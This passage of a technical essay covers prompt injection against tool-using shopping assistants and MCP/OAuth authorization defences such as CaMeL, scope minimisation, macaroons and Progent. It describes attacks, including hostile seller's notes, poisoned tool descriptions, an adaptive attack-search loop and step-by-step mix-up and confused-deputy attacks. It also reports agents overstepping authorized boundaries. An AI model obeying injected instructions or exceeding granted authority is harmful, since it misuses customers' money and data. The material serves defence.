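An attacker needs only one success, so a low success rate per attempt offers limited reassurance. Pass@k, which counts any success in k attempts, is therefore the right measure for attacks, although it is a poor guide to an assistant's reliability. If one note in a thousand worked, a seller whose notes reached 10,000 assistants would succeed about ten times. In the contest, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

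Anthropic publishes figures for repeated prompt injection attempts in its system cards, the reports that accompany its models. VentureBeat reported the February figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers later models.

| Model and test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding, no extra safeguards | 200 | 0% |
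| Opus 4.6, screen use, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, screen use, no extra safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, screen use, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |

Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed comparable setbacks. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the next system card, noted an improvement.

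The setting can matter more than the model. Opus 4.5 had the best score in the contest, but it followed the hostile issue title in every test of Cline's setup, where the title was part of the prompt itself and installing a package looked like a normal step in the job. A shop therefore can't assume that a 2% rate on a general test will apply to its own refund tool.

### Training and filters against adaptive attackers

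Developers train models to ignore instructions in tool results, which probably accounts for much of the recent improvement. They can also add protection outside the model. A filter can scan incoming text and withhold anything that looks like an attack. In spotlighting, the host program marks untrusted text, for instance with tags, and instructs the model to treat it as data. The program can also encode the text as Base64 so that an attacker can't imitate the closing tag, but this makes the text about a third longer. A separate model, which Chrome calls a critic, can compare each planned call with the user's request. The critic never reads the seller's note, so the note can't mislead it directly.

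Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, object that researchers usually test such defences against old attacks. A real attacker can adapt. Their automated search works roughly like this:

```python
while not succeeded:
    attacks = attacker_model.revise(best_attacks, scores)
    scores = [try_against_defence(a) for a in attacks]
    best_attacks = select_highest(attacks, scores)
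```

Adaptive search and other methods defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. On AgentDojo, standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and against a method that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, but adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Models trained to resist known attacks were also vulnerable to adaptive ones.

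One objection is that these attackers had unusual advantages. Nasr and colleagues assumed large computing resources because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. A seller who leaves a note for an unknown assistant gets no score after each attempt. But if the assistant is a commercial product, the seller can open a customer account, connect the same assistant and practise on their own orders. The objection is therefore stronger for an assistant that a company built privately than for one anybody can use.

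Another reply is that imperfect filters can still be useful. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1% over 200 attempts, and filters also stop people who copy old attacks. This is a good reason to use filters, but not to give an assistant more permissions because it has them. Invariant Labs found that many ready-made detectors missed its fairly simple GitHub attack.

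### Keeping private data away from outgoing channels

A developer can instead assume that some injections will succeed and limit what those injections can do. Willison warns against combining private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out. The GitHub assistant had all three: private repositories, public issues and the ability to open a pull request. The attack could not have leaked anything if any one of the three had been missing.

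In the refund example, the private data is the customer's address and order history, and the untrusted text is the seller's note. The outgoing channel could be any field the seller can read. The schema does help here, because a `reason` field limited to three values can't carry a home address the way a free-text field can. If the shop also offered a tool for messaging the seller, the host program could disable it once the model had read a seller's note.

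The rule is hard to follow for an assistant that does many jobs. An inbox contains private messages and text from strangers, so an assistant that can read and send email has the whole combination from one service. Removing the ability to send would make it safer but much less useful.

The rule also does not prevent harmful actions that leak nothing. The seller in the opening example doesn't need private data, only a wrong email address in a refund. An instruction to cancel an order would do just as much harm without any outgoing channel.

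### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL is a design that sets the assistant's actions before any model reads untrusted text. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its parts. A privileged model writes a plan from the user's request, and a quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted data. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

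For the £40 refund, the privileged model receives the customer's message and the tool definitions, but no order data. It might write this plan:

```python
order = getOrder(orderId=1042)
if order.refundable >= 4000:
    createRefund(orderId=1042, amount=4000, reason="damaged")
```

The interpreter runs the first line and stores the order, including the seller's note. Neither model reads the note, because the plan doesn't use it, so a hostile note has no effect. The interpreter then compares the balance with 4,000, checks that every value in the refund call has a permitted origin, and sends the call.

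Now suppose the customer asks for whatever refund the seller offered in the note. Some model has to read it, so the plan calls the quarantined one:

```python
order = getOrder(orderId=1042)
offer = ask_quarantined_model(
    "How much does this note offer, in pence?",
    order.sellerNote, answer_type=int)
createRefund(orderId=1042, amount=offer, reason="damaged")
```

The interpreter labels `offer` as coming from the seller. The shop's policy might look like this:

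| Value in the refund call | Origin | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| `orderId`: 1042 | Customer | Allow |
| `reason`: damaged | Customer | Allow |
| `amount`: the offer | Seller's note | Show the customer and ask |

A hostile note can still make the quarantined model return the wrong number, which is why the policy requires a question. But the note can't add a call to the plan or change where the money goes, because the quarantined model can return only an integer. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an ordinary sandbox permits email at all, an injected instruction can still send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message based on where its contents came from.

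CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. Adaptive attacks threaten this result less than they threaten a filter's, because the interpreter's rules depend on where a value came from, not how it is worded. A better-worded note may fool the quarantined model more often, but it doesn't change those rules. A mistake in the policy could still let an attack through.

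How many fewer tasks the assistant completes depends on what customers ask for. A plan written in advance works for a refund of a known amount, but not for "follow the return instructions in the seller's note", because the planner isn't allowed to read the note. As with other code written in advance, the model also needs to know the field names in each result, which the example shop's file doesn't list. A shop would also have to write a policy for each tool, and strict policies would often interrupt customers.

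*Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the use of a restricted form of Python for plans, because its flexible types and error handling make it difficult to prove that no information leaks. The paper proposes a simpler, purpose-built language.

Poisoned descriptions remain a problem because the privileged model has to read the tool definitions to plan its calls. A false rule in the parcel tracker's description could therefore enter the plan, and the interpreter might then treat the attacker's email address as trusted. The shop can prevent that particular theft without CaMeL by having its server send vouchers only to the email address on the customer's account.

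## How an assistant receives authority to act for a user

Before the shop refunds £40 on order 1042, it needs proof that the assistant may act for the customer who placed the order. The simplest proof is an API key, a long string that the customer copies from the shop's settings into the assistant's settings. Anyone who has the key can use it, and the shop can't distinguish the assistant's requests from those of another program with the same key. A key often has all the account's permissions and works until someone cancels it. Cancelling it cuts off every program that uses it.

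With OAuth, the customer logs in on the shop's own page and approves a list of scopes, and the shop issues the assistant its own access token. The token usually expires soon, and the customer can withdraw the assistant's access without affecting other programs. But OAuth takes several more messages, and a mistake in any of them can give an attacker access.

### The login flow in MCP

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a server that offers only public data may not need it. MCP bases its authorization rules on OAuth for servers that clients reach over HTTP. A server that runs on the user's computer and exchanges messages directly with the host program should instead read its credentials from its local settings.

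Suppose the assistant's client calls `getOrder` on the shop's MCP server without a token. The server refuses, in the format that Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) gives (long lines broken up here and below):

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.shop.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
  scope="orders:read"
```

Status 401 means that the request needs a valid token. `scope` names the permission for this request, and `resource_metadata` is the address of a short file about the MCP server:

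```json
{"resource": "https://mcp.shop.example/mcp",
 "authorization_servers": ["https://login.shop.example"],
 "scopes_supported": ["orders:read"]}
```

The authorization server logs customers in and issues tokens. The client fetches a second file from it, which lists the addresses for logging in and obtaining tokens. A hostile MCP server could supply addresses inside a company's private network at this stage, so clients that run on a company's servers should refuse to fetch those. The client also needs an ID that the authorization server accepts. The recommended kind is the web address of a file describing the assistant.

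The client now opens the customer's browser at the login page. The special characters would normally be encoded:

```http
GET /authorize?response_type=code
  &client_id=https://assistant.example/client.json
  &redirect_uri=https://assistant.example/callback
  &scope=orders:read
  &resource=https://mcp.shop.example/mcp
  &code_challenge=HASH-OF-SECRET
  &code_challenge_method=S256
  &state=RANDOM-VALUE HTTP/1.1
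Host: login.shop.example
```

The customer logs in and allows the assistant to read orders. The authorization server sends the browser back to the assistant's callback address with a one-time code:

```http
HTTP/1.1 302 Found
Location: https://assistant.example/callback
  ?code=ONE-TIME-CODE
  &state=RANDOM-VALUE
  &iss=https://login.shop.example
```

The client exchanges the code for a token without using the browser:

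```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.shop.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=authorization_code
&code=ONE-TIME-CODE
&code_verifier=SECRET
&client_id=https://assistant.example/client.json
&resource=https://mcp.shop.example/mcp
```

It can then repeat the call:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.shop.example
Authorization: Bearer MCP-TOKEN
Mcp-Method: tools/call
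Mcp-Name: getOrder
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
```

The authorization code passes through the browser, where another program might intercept it. The client therefore generates a secret, sends only its hash with the login request, and reveals the secret when it redeems the code. This method, called PKCE, prevents anyone who steals the code from redeeming it without the secret. The random `state` value lets the client check that a response belongs to a login it started.

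### What the other safeguards prevent

When the customer connects a parcel tracker, its MCP server receives a token. If the tracker and the shop use the same authorization server, a dishonest tracker operator could use that token at the shop, unless the shop rejects it. To prevent this, the client names the intended MCP server in the `resource` parameter, and the authorization server records that name in the token as its audience. The shop's MCP server must check the audience and reject a token meant for the tracker. The client must always send `resource`, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, this binds the token to one server only if the authorization server supports the feature.

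The shop's MCP server must not pass the client's token on to the shop's API either. It needs a separate token for that:

```text
assistant  → MCP server:  token for mcp.shop.example
MCP server → shop's API:  token for api.shop.example
```

If the API accepted the client's token, a thief who stole it could call the API directly and bypass any limits in the MCP server, such as a maximum number of refunds per hour. The API's logs might also show the wrong program as the source of a refund, which would make a theft harder to investigate.

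The `iss` value in the browser's response identifies the authorization server that answered. It protects against a mix-up attack, which could work like this:

1. The customer connects a discount finder whose authorization server belongs to an attacker.
2. That server redirects the browser to the shop's real login page, using the assistant's public client ID and the hash from the client's own request.
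3. The customer recognises the shop and approves.
4. The client receives the shop's code but believes that it came from the discount finder, so it sends the code and the secret to the attacker.
5. The attacker redeems them at the shop for a token.

PKCE does not stop this attack because the client itself hands over the secret. Under the July 2026 rules, the client records which authorization server it expects before it opens the browser. The response contains the shop's `iss` instead of the discount finder's, so the client stops before step 4. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* explains that the attack suits MCP because one client may deal with a dozen authorization servers at once.

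The protection has a gap because authorization servers "should" send `iss` but don't have to. If the shop's server neither sends nor advertises it, the client proceeds without the check. The maintainers expect to make sending `iss` compulsory in a later revision. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changes also require a client to store its own credentials under the name of the authorization server that issued them, and to register again if the MCP server switches to another one. Otherwise, a hostile MCP server could name a new authorization server and collect credentials meant for the old one.

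### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its authority on the attacker's behalf. In MCP, the deputy can be a proxy, an MCP server that connects many assistants to another company's API. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes the attack in detail. Applied to the shop, it needs a proxy that uses one fixed client ID at the shop, `refund-proxy`, for all its users, and lets any new assistant register itself:

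1. The customer connects a genuine assistant through the proxy and approves `refund-proxy` on the shop's page. The shop stores a cookie in the browser so that it won't have to ask again.
2. An attacker registers a false assistant with the proxy, giving `attacker.example` as its callback address.
3. The attacker sends the customer a link that starts a login for the false assistant.
4. The customer clicks. The shop finds its cookie for `refund-proxy`, skips the approval page and sends a code to the proxy.
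5. The proxy creates a code of its own and sends it to `attacker.example`, where the attacker exchanges it for a token.

The attacker can now request refunds through the proxy as that customer. Every program followed its ordinary procedure, but the shop treated the customer's single approval of the proxy as approval for every assistant using it. To prevent this, the proxy should show its own approval page for each new assistant before it contacts the shop. The page must name the assistant, the scopes and the callback address, and the proxy must reject any callback address that doesn't exactly match the registered one.

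An assistant that obeys a hostile seller's note is also a confused deputy. OAuth doesn't prevent this kind of attack, because the request comes from the real assistant with a valid token.

### Working out the smallest set of scopes

To follow the principle of least privilege, the assistant should have only the scopes that the refund needs. The shop's OpenAPI file lists them by operation, so a program can collect them:

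```python
needed = set()
for operation in ["getOrder", "createRefund"]:
    needed |= required_scopes(spec, operation)

# needed == {"orders:read", "refunds:write"}
```

If the MCP server uses the same scope names as the API, a converter could store the scopes each tool requires alongside that tool. The server could then name the right scope whenever it refuses a call.

OpenAPI can also express alternatives. Suppose the shop had no `orders:read`, and either of two other scopes allowed a program to read an order:

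```yaml
security:
  - shopLogin: [orders:write]
  - shopLogin: [account:read]
```

A caller needs to satisfy only one of the two entries. If the shop's developer put both scopes in a single entry by mistake, a caller would need both. Even with the correct file, it is unclear which scope grants less access. `orders:write` covers only orders but lets the caller change them, while `account:read` is read-only but might also reveal addresses and saved cards.

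In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) generated tasks from the permission tables of Microsoft Graph, which gives access to Microsoft's business services, and of Google's APIs, then searched for the smallest sets of permissions that would allow each task. About 30% of the Graph tasks had two or more such sets, none containing another, compared with 3.2% of the Google tasks. For example, either of two scopes was enough to read a project's details in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. One scope allowed 286 operations, 144 of which changed something, while the other allowed 565 operations, only 61 of which changed something. The tasks didn't come from real assistants, so the rates may not match daily use.

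Permissions that are sufficient for the same task can give very different amounts of access. One Graph task, managing records of which apps have permissions, can be done with a permission that covers 11 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) or with one that covers 355. Microsoft gives both the same privilege rating. Xu also had six leading models make 1,708 choices from lists of sufficient permission sets. The models avoided sets that contained a smaller sufficient set 99% of the time. But in 22.1% of choices, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk, such as the number of operations that change data, and better on at least one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the permissions.

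Most public OpenAPI files don't contain enough information for this calculation. Xu tried 1,500 tasks on 1,263 of them and found no competing sets, because the `security` field mostly described how a caller logs in rather than what a login permits. If a shop's file lists only "API key" under every operation, a converter has no basis for choosing scopes.

Errors in the declarations have different effects:

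| Error in the shop's file | Effect on the refund |
|---|---|
| `createRefund` lists only `orders:read` | The shop refuses the call until the client gets the missing scope |
| `createRefund` also lists `customers:delete` | The refund succeeds, and the token can delete customers too |
| `createRefund` has no security declaration | A converter may send no token, and the shop refuses the call |

Only the second error goes unnoticed, because nothing fails. MCP can lead to a similar problem. If the server's first refusal doesn't specify a scope, the client should request every scope listed in `scopes_supported`. The maintainers reason that a general-purpose client can't know which scopes matter, so the user can decide at login. But if a developer copied every scope from the shop's OpenAPI file into that list, the customer would have to approve `customers:delete` or give up on the refund. The MCP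 project lists publishing all scopes in `scopes_supported` as a common mistake.

### How permissions accumulate

After reading the order, the assistant has a token with `orders:read` and calls `createRefund`. The server recognises the token but refuses the call:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="refunds:write",
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.shop.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp"
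```

The client can now start step-up authorization. It adds the new scope to those it has already requested, opens the login page again and requests `orders:read refunds:write`. If the customer agrees, the client receives a new token and repeats the refund call. It should stop retrying after a few failed attempts.

The client asks for both scopes because a new token with only `refunds:write` would no longer let it read orders. The next `getOrder` call would fail, the client would request `orders:read` alone, and then the next refund would fail. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* reports that the company hit this kind of endless loop when its server named only the scope for the current call. The earlier rules didn't specify whether a client should add the new scope to the old ones or replace them.

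Adding them has a cost in a long conversation:

| Customer's request | Scope added | Scopes in the token afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "What did I pay for order 1042?" | `orders:read` | 1 |
| "Get me £40 back." | `refunds:write` | 2 |
| "Send future orders to my office." | `profile:write` | 3 |
| "Has the seller written to me?" | `messages:read` | 4 |

When the assistant reads the seller's message, its token still permits refunds and address changes, although the last request needs neither. A hostile message could cause the assistant to use both permissions. The step-up procedure has no stage where the client gives scopes back.

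Requesting scopes one at a time rarely gives a client a larger set than the task requires. Xu simulated 23,448 tasks of two to eight steps on Google's APIs. A client that took the narrowest sufficient scope at each step ended with the smallest possible set for the whole task at least 98.8% of the time. The problem in the shop example is that the client keeps permissions after the steps that needed them. Short-lived access tokens are only a limited fix, because many clients also have a refresh token, which they can use to get a new access token with the same scopes without asking the user.

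Permissions in other systems also tend to outlast their use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, in which users and programs used only 1% of their permissions. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that request more scopes as they gain features and keep them after the features are removed.

A host program could start each task with a new token, or it could keep separate tokens for reading and refunds and send the refund token only with `createRefund` calls. Either approach requires more logins or more bookkeeping. The MCP project recommends that servers list related scopes together to reduce prompts, even though some scopes may never be needed.

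### What servers do in practice

Of the 87 servers in Mastouri and colleagues' July 2025 sample that relied entirely on a company's API, 48.3% used API keys, 10.3% used OAuth, and 17.2% used a bearer token, which works much like a key if the user has to paste it in. About half of the 87 servers could run only on the user's own computer, where MCP's OAuth rules don't apply, so the low figure for OAuth isn't evidence that developers broke the rules.

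Two newer surveys examined servers on the internet. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 servers using search engines for internet-connected machines. Of these, 40.6% required no login, 30.5% used OAuth and 29.0% used a key or fixed token. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 servers and found that 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. That audit tested servers by calling them, which probably favours servers that accept calls from anyone and may partly explain why it found a smaller share using OAuth.

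A server without a login isn't necessarily dangerous. Most of those that Zhou and colleagues examined in a random sample were tests or demonstrations. One, however, was a company's internal customer database that had lost its protection by mistake, letting anyone read more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers. *Exposed by Design* also counted 687 tools that offered a way to run commands on the server's machine without a login.

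Using OAuth doesn't guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in detail, and every one had at least one flaw:

| Flaw | Servers out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register an assistant with any callback address | 114 |
| The server accepts logins without PKCE or with a weak form of it | 81 |
| The approval page doesn't show the callback address | 72 |

With the first flaw, an attacker can register an assistant under a familiar name and send the customer a login link. The customer approves on the shop's real page, and the authorization code goes to the attacker. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the login and knows the secret.

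The researchers chose servers that let clients register automatically, because other servers would have needed manual work. Registration flaws are therefore more common in this group than among OAuth servers in general. The researchers did not take over real accounts, but nine of the flaws received entries in the public CVE list of security vulnerabilities. The July 2026 revision discourages automatic registration but still allows it for older authorization servers.

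The rapid changes to the standard probably explain some of this. MCP had no login requirements in November 2024. It adopted OAuth in March 2025, added the audience check in June and made web addresses the preferred client IDs in November. A server that followed the early 2025 rules would lack several current safeguards. The newer client IDs also don't prevent impersonation when an assistant runs on the customer's computer. The assistant's callback address is then usually `localhost`, meaning the same machine, so another program there can pose as the assistant. The authorization server would still show the genuine assistant's name, so it should warn the customer about such addresses.

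### Passing authority to another agent

If the assistant hands the refund to a specialist agent run by another company and shares its own token with that agent, the agent gets every scope in the token, and the shop can't tell the two programs apart. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent working for another agent should get no more authority than its part of the task requires.

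Token exchange, an extension of OAuth defined in RFC 8693, can produce a narrower token. The specialist agent sends the authorization server one token that represents the customer and another that represents itself:

```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.shop.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=CUSTOMER-TOKEN
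&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=REFUND-AGENT-TOKEN
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&scope=refunds:write
&resource=https://mcp.shop.example/mcp
```

The new token might contain this:

```json
{"sub": "customer-88",
 "aud": "https://mcp.shop.example/mcp",
 "scope": "refunds:write",
 "act": {"sub": "refund-agent",
         "act": {"sub": "assistant"}}}
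```

`sub` is the customer, and `act` is the agent now acting for them. The inner `act` records that the assistant acted earlier. The specialist can request refunds but can't read messages or change an address. The shop's logs can show the whole chain, but under RFC 8693 the inner entry is only a record, so the shop must base its decision on the customer, the current agent and the token's other top-level fields.

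*AIP* (2026), which proposes a separate identity system for agents, objects that OAuth tokens don't record the delegation chain and that holders can't narrow a token's permissions. The first objection is true of the ordinary tokens in MCP's login flow but not of tokens with an `act` field. The second is fair, since the holder has to make another request to the authorization server each time. That server also has to recognise every agent in the chain, which is difficult if the agents belong to companies with no prior agreement.

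MCP doesn't yet have a standard way for an agent to receive authority when the user isn't present to approve it. Agent identity is one of five priorities in MCP's roadmap of 22 August 2026, quoted in *From Humans at the Screen to Processes in the Cloud* (2026). According to the roadmap, the present model "centers on a human clicking approval in a browser", while agents increasingly run in the cloud for users who are offline or pass narrower permissions to other agents. Until there is a standard, developers may fall back on pasted keys and long-lived tokens.

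### Access that a company manages

An employer may want to decide which services an employee's assistant can reach. McLuckie (2026), in *7-28 Hands MCP to Platform Teams*, describes a common situation in which developers connected a dozen MCP servers to their coding agents before the staff responsible for the company's systems could ask any questions.

With MCP's optional Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, an employee logs in once with the company's identity provider, the system that manages staff accounts. The assistant's client then requests a signed statement from that system, addressed to an authorization server such as a supplier's. If company policy allows the connection, the client exchanges the statement for an access token, and the employee sees no separate approval page.

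This spares employees repeated decisions and lets the company revoke an assistant's access in one place. But a policy that allows too many scopes gives the assistant too much access for every employee it covers, and none of them can question the list. The supplier's authorization server must also support the extension and trust the company's identity provider, so the method suits business software better than an ordinary online shop.

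### Criticism of the 2026 rules

Partee and Tigera present the July changes mainly as a way to make each party's identity explicit. Other companies object that identity and scopes aren't enough to decide whether a particular action should be allowed. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec* points out that a token may permit tool calls in general, but the server must still decide whether this caller may delete this customer. Scopes are also coarse. For example, `refunds:write` names an operation but not an amount or a recipient, a limitation that *Beyond OAuth* (2026) tries to remove.

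WorkOS criticises the name "step-up authorization", which in other systems can mean asking a person to confirm their identity again. In MCP it concerns only missing scopes. If the customer granted `refunds:write` at 9 a.m., MCP's rules require no further approval for a refund request at noon, even if the customer has left the computer and a seller's note prompted the request. The shop has no standard way to refuse the request until a person confirms it. WorkOS sells login and authorization software, so it benefits from publicising this gap, but its description of the rules is accurate. A shop can build its own confirmation page for refunds, but some assistants may not handle the interruption properly.

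## How narrowly a permission can be drawn

A customer who asks for £40 back on order 1042 is giving permission for one refund, on that order, of at most £40, within the next ten minutes or so. The scope `refunds:write` permits much more:

| | What the customer means | What `refunds:write` permits |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 1042 | Any order on the account |
| Amount | At most £40 | Everything still refundable |
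| Number | One refund | Any number |
| Time | Ten minutes | Until the token expires, or longer with a refresh token |

The shop's own checks still prevent refunds of more than the customer paid. But an assistant that obeys a hostile seller's note could refund every order on the account and, if the shop offers vouchers, send them all to the seller.

Saltzer and Schroeder stated the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Every program and user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They also wanted programs to start with no access and receive only what someone explicitly permits. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes both rules and observes that coding agents routinely break them by starting with their user's access to files, credentials and the network.

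*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists five levels at which the principle applies to an assistant: the tools the model can see, whether the current step needs a tool, the values in the call, the amount of data returned, and the authority a second agent receives. Leaving out `deleteCustomer` narrows the list of tools, and the customer's limits on the refund restrict the values in the call.

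A shop could define narrower scopes, such as one for refunds under £50, but *Beyond OAuth* argues that scopes can't be made narrow enough. Every combination of order, amount and payment method would need its own scope, and some values don't exist when the user logs in. If someone asks an assistant to pay off a quarter of a credit card balance, the amount depends on a balance that nobody has looked up yet.

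### Three ways to write the £40 limit

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), define a parameter called `authorization_details`, which carries a structured permission in OAuth messages. For the refund, it might contain this:

```json
[{"type": "shop_refund",
  "locations": ["https://mcp.shop.example/mcp"],
  "actions": ["create"],
  "identifier": "1042",
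  "max_amount": 4000,
  "max_uses": 1}]
```

The standard defines the first four fields, and the shop invented the last two. The client sends the object with its login request, and the shop can then ask the customer to approve "one refund of up to £40 on order 1042" instead of "manage refunds". The shop issues a token that lasts ten minutes, and its server checks every call against the object. The server also has to record when the customer's one refund has been used. If the MCP server calls the shop's API with a separate token, it must either enforce the limits itself or get them into that token too.

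*Beyond OAuth* objects that the client needs to know every value at login, and that each call in a longer task needs its own permission. The customer then has to confirm every step. That is a serious problem for a task with 20 calls, but not for a single refund of a known amount.

A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, but from which nobody can remove them. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, proposed it as a more flexible replacement for the cookies that websites use. The refund might look like this:

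```text
identifier  refund-pass-7f3
c_1         operation = createRefund
c_2         orderId = 1042
c_3         amount <= 4000
c_4         uses <= 1
c_5         time < 2026-12-05T14:10:00Z
signature   s_5
```

The signature comes from a chain of HMACs. An HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key, so only someone with the key can calculate it. The shop starts with its own secret key, k, and every later step uses the previous result as its key:

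```text
s_0 = HMAC(k, identifier)
s_i = HMAC(s_{i-1}, c_i)
```

If the shop issues the macaroon without caveats, its signature is s_0. The host program can then add the five caveats, calculate s_5 and discard the earlier signatures without contacting the shop. When a call arrives, the shop recalculates the chain from k, compares the result with s_5 and checks that every caveat is true. Removing the time limit would require s_4, which can't be calculated from s_5. Adding a sixth caveat is easy, since s_5 is the key for the next step. A host program could use this to give a specialist agent a token limited to £20. With an ordinary OAuth token, it would have to make another request to the authorization server.

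The protection fails if the assistant can still reach the original macaroon. The shop must also reject any macaroon containing a caveat it doesn't understand, because ignoring the caveat would remove a restriction. Madden (2024) explains how ordinary OAuth limits, such as the scope and the expiry time, can become caveats, but lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons.

The third option is a gateway, a program between the model and the shop that checks each call before it leaves. It can be part of the host program or a separate proxy. Its rule for the refund might look like this:

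```json
{"effect": "allow",
 "tool": "createRefund",
 "arguments": {
   "orderId": {"const": 1042},
   "amount": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 4000}},
 "maxCalls": 1,
 "expires": "2026-12-05T14:10:00Z"}
```

The part under `arguments` is JSON Schema, so it is a stricter version of the tool's own input schema that applies to one task.

| | Who enforces the limit | Changes at the shop | What a hijacked assistant could still do |
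|---|---|---|---|
| `refunds:write` | The shop | None | Refund everything on every order |
| `authorization_details` | The shop | Login page, tokens and server checks | Make one refund of up to £40 on order 1042 |
| Macaroon | The shop | Tokens and server checks | The same, unless it finds the original token |
| Gateway rule | The gateway | None | The same, unless it gets around the gateway |

A hostile note influences only the calls the model writes, and those go through the gateway. Malicious code on the same machine, like the code in the attack on Cline, may be able to bypass the gateway by reading the token and calling the shop directly, in which case only the shop's own checks would help.

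None of the three versions specifies how the shop pays, so a hostile note could still turn the £40 into a voucher for the seller. The customer would need a further limit, such as `method = card`, which somebody has to think of in advance.

Writing the limits into the model's instructions is not a substitute for any of these. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models on 286 tasks in which the user's authorization had defined boundaries, and the agents overstepped those boundaries in 19.2% of runs. Ordinary pressures in the tasks caused more of these violations than prompt injections did.

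### Progent and its rule language

Progent is a gateway of this kind, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, designed for tool calls by language models. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its inputs:

```text
allow getOrder when { orderId == 1042 }
allow createRefund when {
  orderId == 1042 and amount <= 4000 and reason == "damaged" }
  fallback return "Only £40 on order 1042. Try other values."
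```

Conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list, match a text pattern, and combine other conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Progent checks `forbid` rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, a blocked call returns an error message so that the model can try something else, but the fallback can instead end the run or ask the user. Because conditions cover only the inputs of a call, limits such as "once" or "within ten minutes" need separate code.

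A language model writes the rules for each task. It starts from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. After a tool call, it can propose new rules based on the result. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can ever be true together, then compares the two sets:

```text
A(P)  = all calls that the current rules allow
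A(P') = all calls that the proposed rules allow

A(P') ⊆ A(P)   apply the new rules automatically
otherwise      ask for approval
```

Suppose `getOrder` shows that only £35 is still refundable. Lowering the limit to 3,500 allows fewer calls than before, so it takes effect immediately. If a seller's note leads the model to add a rule for sending email, the solver finds a call that the new rules allow and the old ones would have blocked, so the change has to wait for approval. Even when its output is wrong, the model can't give the agent more authority without approval. This guarantee doesn't cover the original rules, which may already be too broad.

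Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on another set of attacks, ASB, with GPT-4o both running the agent and writing the rules:

| Test | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, original rules never updated | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On AgentDojo, the researchers had also written a general rule that allowed harmless reading tools, but on ASB the model wrote all the rules. In both tests, the researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo were expansions, and when a careful person reviewed the original rules and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the right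 tools, and rules written by hand stopped these too.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when they write rules by hand and because a hostile tool result could cause an update that loosens the limits. The solver reduces the second problem to cases where someone approves the change. Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks on the update step, again with automatic approval, which raised the attack success rate only slightly. Progent doesn't address attacks that stay within the rules, such as a product page that persuades the agent to choose a worse product.

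### What such systems would have allowed

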